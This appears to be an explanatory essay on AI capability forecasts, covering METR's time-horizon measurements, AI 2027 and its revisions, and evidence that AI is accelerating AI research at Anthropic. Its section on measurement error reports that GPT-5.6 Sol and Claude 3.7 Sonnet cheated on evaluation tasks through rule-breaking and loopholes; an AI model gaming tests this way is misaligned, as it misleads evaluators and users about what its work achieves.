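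Each model then tries every task several times, with tools for writing and running code, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) described in March, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The number β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

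For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Tasks have to be about a tenth as long for the model's chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

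The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

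### The series and its doubling time

Most of the horizons below come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The estimate for April 2026 comes from METR's data as reported in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
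| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | Above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings |

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table uses the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 and uncorrected figures for the models up to Opus 4.5. Mixing the two hardly affects the trend, since 20% is only a third of a doubling.

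The horizon's doubling time depends on the year the data start. It is 196 days for models from 2019 onwards (the "seven months" reported in many news stories), 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards. In October 2026, Malo and colleagues refitted the 2023 series with newer models and got 129 days. At that rate, the horizon multiplies by about seven each year.

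The 89-day figure is the least reliable of these because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models. It is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

There is better evidence that progress has been faster than the seven-month trend. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to only the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and used it to predict the eight leading models that came later. All eight did better than predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she guessed the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, which was already above the long-run trend. By early March she thought this guess was much too low.

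*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how hard the tasks are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 may have come from moving through this easier range.

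But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, from one hour in February 2025 to twelve in February 2026. That is about 3.6 doublings in just under a year, or one every three months or so. On METR's private tasks alone, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is lower, at 7.2 hours, which implies one doubling every four months.

### Where 2027 and 2028 come from

Projecting a trend forward requires a target, usually a work-month of 167 hours or a work-year of 2,000 hours. METR's 2025 extrapolation of its original trend reaches the work-month target in 2030.

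Starting from Opus 4.6 gives an earlier date. A work-month is about 14 times its 12-hour horizon, or 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that would take about 15 months at four months per doubling, ending in May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take until spring 2028. For 80% success, the best starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. The last two columns of the table show the dates that Malo and colleagues calculated from lines fitted to many models.

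| Target | Doublings away | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023 | Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50% | 3.8 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-year at 50% | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | – |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year at 80% | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 | January 2030 | August 2032 |

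At the 89-day pace, the work-month at 50% would come as early as January 2027.

Malo and colleagues' dates are later mainly because their projection has a lower starting point. Their line runs through the middle of the data and excludes horizons above 16 hours, while the simple calculation starts at Opus 4.6, which lies above the line, and assumes that this gap will last. To test how much the dates depend on the choice of models, they resampled the models at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. In 90% of the runs with data since 2023, the date for reaching a one-work-month horizon at 50% success fell between April 2027 and February 2028. This range does not cover uncertainty about the tasks. Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation and say the dates do not show when agents could reliably build and maintain a whole software product.

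Their fitted line also puts the horizon at a 40-hour work-week around December 2026, which would be an early check on the projection. METR's old suite can't be used for this check because none of its tasks takes over 30 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new evaluations include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

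All of these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. METR has found no sign of a slowdown, and an exponential curve fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink, because an AI with fully general ability could presumably handle a task of any length. The AI Futures Project includes this shrinkage in its forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, and the date depends heavily on how much the doubling time shrinks.

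### How much the measurements could be wrong

An error in a model's estimated horizon shifts the projected date by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time adds up over the whole projection. For instance, if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were half the estimate, models would reach a horizon of one work-month one doubling later, a delay of four to seven months.

The horizons are uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and about one such estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. If horizons double every four months, they would reach one work-month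 around October 2027 if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, and would have reached it in July 2026 if it were 66 hours, the top.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. The horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects this sensitivity to a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that luck or overfitting on the longest tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

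Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which then extends further into the long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. Most of the reasonable alternative analyses that METR tried would reduce the 50% horizons of recent models. For example, correcting for errors in task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's to about 7.6 hours, though METR is very unsure of the size of this correction.

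The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. A systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested source of bias is that the people who did the harder tasks may also have been more skilled. If so, METR has recorded those tasks as shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier ones, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

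Cheating is a newer problem and harder to correct for. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours under that rule. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours, well over a work-month. R&D World reports that excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

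The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month pace. An employer would prefer METR's usual rule, because a program that only appears to work is of no use. But the rule may understate what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task without one. Under either estimate, forecasters could no longer use the old suite to date the next few doublings.

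### From software to other paid work

The typical-adult threshold covers most desk work, but METR's tasks are nearly all technical. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), applied a similar method to mathematics, self-driving, computer use and other fields. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

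A gap of that size is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If AI's ability to use a computer by sight improves as fast as its ability to do software tasks but stays that far behind, it would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month of work in 2029 if the doubling time is four months, and in 2031 or 2032 if it is seven. This delay matters for the bookkeeper, who spends her day in an accounting program. Two reasons to expect a shorter delay are that the gap dates from 2025 and may have narrowed since, and that a firm can sometimes connect an AI directly to its software, so the AI doesn't need to use the screen.

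For some work, task length may be the wrong measure. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, a researcher who helped write the original paper mentions that OpenAI found no relation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them, although higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. He does not know why. The MIT study and the Remote Labor Index likewise found that success depended little or not at all on length. If a job's length isn't what makes it hard for AI, a longer horizon doesn't show when AI will be able to do it.

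Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A computer has to be able to score every task METR uses, so few of the tasks require judgement about what a good result would be. None involves working with others, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they weren't representative enough.

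METR accepts much of this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of automatic tests. METR also acknowledges that its human times are those of newcomers to a project. A professional who already knows the project would be faster, so a 167-hour task may be rather less than a month of an experienced employee's work. METR's main defence is that it meant to measure the rate of improvement rather than how long a job a firm can hand over. A constant gap between tests and real work delays the forecast dates without changing that rate.

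It therefore matters whether the gap is constant, and OpenAI's internal figures offer a check. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of task. In a separate breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

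Applying METR's formula to these percentages, with a typical length for each group of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The leading model reached two hours on METR's suite in April 2025, so the horizon on real tasks lags by about a year and a half. The real-task horizon doubled about every five months, which is between the two rates used above. At that pace it would reach a work-month in spring 2029. This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and it may understate progress if researchers give their agents harder work as their trust in them grows.

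Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the OpenAI data more pessimistically. He argues that real work is falling further behind the extrapolations every month, and points to slow growth in the 80% horizon between June and October. The same rough calculation also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but both figures are little better than guesses because they are far shorter than any task in the data. On this evidence, agents are finishing more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

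METR's new evaluations show a similar weakness in work that is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is unclear or takes a long time to establish. That is a reason to expect models to stay better at software than at much other office work, and a trend measured on software tasks to give dates that are too early for office work as a whole.

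### Success rates and month-long tasks

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half their tasks. METR's researcher notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98%, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives 98% success only on tasks of about eight minutes, and that figure is read off the curve rather than measured directly. To fit a 99% horizon properly, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

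METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so horizons at higher success rates probably grow at a similar pace but reach a given length later. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of ten months at the faster pace and nearly a year and a half at the slower one. The delay for 98% would be several times longer.

Two things could make the delay matter less. A model tends to succeed at the same tasks every time, so a firm can learn which tasks those are and give it only those. Some results are also easy to check, so the firm can throw away a bad one and try again. But the need for people does not shrink as fast as the horizon grows. METR's researcher expects that an AI that fails half as often will fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

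It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean at work. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and hard to divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. By that standard, the bookkeeper rarely does a task longer than a day. An AI might match her on every task without a month-long horizon, if it could remember the firm's affairs between tasks. Conversely, an AI that could write software alone for a month might still be unable to get a missing receipt from a colleague. METR's researcher points out that most human projects of that length involve other people, while no task in METR's suite involved dealing with a person. He therefore thinks it is risky to speculate about the effects of horizons of months or years.

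In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observed that many readers took METR's first results as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. The post argued that the results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts but otherwise revealed little about AGI. Faster doublings since then have weakened the evidence against those forecasts, but a time horizon measured on software tasks still doesn't show that AI can do a whole job.

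### Placing people on a scale of AI ability

The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index can also be projected forward, and the index covers more than software. Epoch AI compiles it from many benchmarks, using a method that its researchers developed with Google DeepMind. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, that each benchmark has a single level of difficulty, and that a model's score depends on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty. It then finds the levels that best fit all the known scores. The index can therefore compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

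The resulting numbers mean little by themselves, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale. It collected human scores from earlier studies and treated each group of people as if it were another model.

| Group | Level on the scale | When the leading AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
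| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, as of GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 (May 2027 to March 2028) |

AI took roughly two and a half years to climb the two points from average human to domain expert. Top performers are another two points up, so in a straight-line projection AI reaches their level in late 2027. Progress may have sped up since. A METR report covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index. If the leading models of all companies had sped up as much, they would reach the top performers' level around the end of 2026.

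When the Lab posted its results on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the claims could not be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts can all still find work. The Lab replied that its claims compared accuracy on technical and scientific test questions, and that experts who took these tests under a time limit scored lower than the leading models. It did not claim that the models could replace them at work.

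The reply is fair, but if we accept it, the label "average human" hardly fits. One of the three scores behind that group is the 34.5% that online crowd workers got on exam questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects outside their own fields. The typical-adult threshold compares AI with people doing work they know. METR's data show a large difference between the two. GPT-3.5, the leading model of late 2022, could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds.

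The choice of tests also affects the order of the groups. The Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense, because people find them easy and AI has found them hard. With those included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. A single scale can't sensibly rank people and AI if they find different things difficult.

The 2027 date is based on especially little data. Most groups have only two to four human scores, and the top performers have two. One is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of competition problems, and the other is from the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The interval from May 2027 to March 2028 therefore looks too narrow. Even if AI matches these top performers on time, it will have done so on tests with definite answers, and it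 may still be unable to run a small firm's accounts for a month.

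## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Dates projected from METR's time horizons assume that AI keeps improving at a steady rate. Many of the forecasters who expect very capable AI in 2027 think the rate will rise, because AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. A model that takes over some of the coding and experiments speeds up work on the next model, which takes over more and speeds up work on the one after that. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They call it an intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people.

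### How a speed-up shortens the wait

The research speed-up is how many months of progress, measured at a fixed earlier pace, a company makes in one calendar month. A company with a speed-up of 2 makes two years of progress in one year. If its speed-up stayed at 2, an ability eight years away at the old pace would take four years, and a harder one sixteen years away would take eight.

| Pace of progress | Wait for the nearer ability | Wait for the harder ability |
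|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 8 years | 16 years |
| Twice the old pace | 4 years | 8 years |
| Three times the old pace | 2 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Twice the old pace in the first year, then doubling every year | 2 years 3 months | Just over 3 years |

A constant speed-up divides the wait for every ability by the same factor. A growing speed-up shortens the wait for distant abilities by a larger factor than the wait for near ones. In the last row, the harder ability takes twice as much progress as the nearer one but arrives only ten months later. The distance to the last missing abilities therefore matters much less to a forecaster who expects a strong loop than to one who expects steady progress.

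The first models in this tradition measured the distance to transformative AI in computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. She then forecast when someone could afford that much. Her median was around 2050, and she moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) focused on the feedback loop that arises as AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, including research on AI itself. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of that work to all of it. Later models kept this loop but used measurements of what AI does at software companies instead of comparisons with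 brains.

### AI 2027's two calculations

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the plot: coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The forecast behind the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the first step, a "superhuman coder", will arrive. It defines this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as its company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

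Their first method extrapolates the time horizon. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. They estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months.

Ten working years of 2,000 hours are 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take just over six years, until spring 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case the time needed for n doublings is

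T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

16.3 doublings take about 37 months, which moves the date to April 2028. The total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed, so under this assumption models reach every horizon, including 1,200 years, by December 2028.

The blogger titotal criticised this curve-fitting in 2025. Its weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the forecasters chose rather than estimated from data. When doublings shorten at this rate, the result barely depends on the required horizon, which Lifland could only place between a month and 1,200 years. If the reduction were 5%, a ten-year horizon would arrive 14 months later, in mid-2029, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite would move from 2028 to 2032.

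Lifland and Jurkovic expected the doubling time to shrink for two reasons. The doubling time since 2024 was about half the long-run figure, though they had few data points for it. Also, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than from one-day to two-day tasks, though they were unsure whether this carries over to AI. In a December 2025 disclaimer, they acknowledged that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and argued that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a fair reason for a wide interval, but it gives little support to the median.

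The second method, benchmarks plus gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks with graded scores. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. A curve through past high scores reached the level of the best humans in 2026. They then listed what a system at that level still could not do at a real AI company and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each gap. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates.

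| Gap, in months at the 2024 pace (medians) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague goal, without tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
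| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Simple sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Compared with the AI specialists, the professional forecasters expected much more trouble from work without a clear test of success. In late 2026, models still do badly on this kind of work.

The model applies the feedback loop when it converts these months into calendar time. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the speed-up grows from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. That growth would cut Lifland's 42.5 months to about 22. A bug in the published code made the speed-up grow too early. Halfway through the example, the code gave 3.06 instead of the correct 1.87, and with the bug the same 42.5 months would shrink to about 16. The team disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

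| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks plus gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizon, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmarks plus gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

Lifland revised his figures in May after feedback. His new median was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. Even in April, his overall forecast was three years later than the year in the scenario's title. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, had a median of 2028. The title gives the most likely year (the mode), but many readers took it for a median.

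### Later medians, then earlier ones

The group replaced both methods with a single simulation in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The new model forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier because of the companies' recent progress. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

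When a reader asked why two people with the same model were two years apart, Lifland traced most of the gap in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo assumed a current doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Giving Kokotajlo's version the longer time moved its date from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Changing that as well moved the date to December 2029, within a month of what Lifland's own parameters gave. (His overall median was later still, because he adds time for things the model leaves out.)

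Lifland's horizon of 125 years doesn't match the length of any real task. It is so high because he requires greater reliability than Kokotajlo does and counts time differently when many people share a task. Nobody can check either number, and the difference between them alone accounts for 14 months.

In August 2026 the group therefore looked for quantities with a clearer finishing line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows is the uplift minus one. If u₀ is today's uplift and D is the time in which that part doubles, the uplift after t months is

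u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1, and a required uplift of 20. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The uplift would therefore reach 20 in May 2028.

The target matters less here than it did with time horizons. The group's full model requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds only three or four months. The estimate's main weakness is its starting value. Anthropic's staff reported a typical uplift of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low because developers who valued AI highly were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Starting from 1.2 would put the automated coder in spring 2029, a year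 later than Kokotajlo's estimate.

The third anchor was revenue, which at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extended this relationship and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on a company's margins and how much computing power it sets aside for customers.

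Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors agreed, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for all three, although he says he did so before working out the results. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. From this update onwards, all the group's dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

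### What METR found inside Anthropic

The forecasts changed abruptly in November 2026, when METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Four METR researchers studied internal test scores and training data and interviewed staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they concluded that the company's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

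METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The result depends partly on the scores of three internal models that are better than any on public sale. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after.

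Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies that AI makes researchers much more than twice as productive. An AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power. If computing power is still growing at the same rate, software must account for the whole speed-up, so software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

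Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with software progress proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computing power. If experiment computing power stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the factor for labour is now about 10. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

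The two figures agree fairly well, but both are uncertain. Cotra's depends on weighting labour and experiments equally, and the other is based on self-reported productivity. Outsiders also can't check METR's central claim, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing.

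Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. It also has a reason not to overstate this number, because a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in its safety policy that carries commitments on security and monitoring. In August it said its models had not reached that threshold. Cotra reports that by November it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

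### The November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier by more than in any previous update that year. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, with individual medians between May and November. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

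They translate METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI (80% of a gain of about 90%). In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI research reaches that pace five months later. Their own simulation, with Kokotajlo's parameters from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
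|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing benefit from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
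| Davidson's toy model | The loop itself, assuming that software progress alone can sustain it | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only those simulated futures that already show a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which by itself would make their dates too late. But the six methods are much less independent than they may appear. Several start from the same twelve months at Anthropic, and two use what staff say about their own productivity. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

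The February date deserves the least trust. The group got it by discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which left a small and extreme minority. The model had given the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, so it may be flawed, and filtering its results would not fix that. The group looked for a flaw but could not reach strong conclusions. They also say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes, though they think it very unlikely that these would overturn the main result.

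At the lower end of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, so AI's contribution would be a speed-up of 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in the field, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. A speed-up of 1.24 would therefore have surprised him very little, and would hardly have justified moving a median forecast by years.

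The post also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach the group's more demanding milestone before 2028. At that milestone, AI outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. Such a system would be far above the typical-adult threshold, so a consistent forecast must give that threshold at least the same odds by the same date.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings and still thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months about their own pace.

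### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An explosion in AI progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without more computing power, so a company can double its pace without heading for one. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first five take about 20 months, and the total never exceeds 30 months however many follow. If each further doubling takes 20% more time, because the remaining ideas are harder, the first five take about 45 months and progress keeps slowing. A survey of staff during the first doubling might give the same results in both cases.

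*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first link, because a moderate gain in ability produced a lot of extra labour. The third also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, for instance in reinforcement learning.

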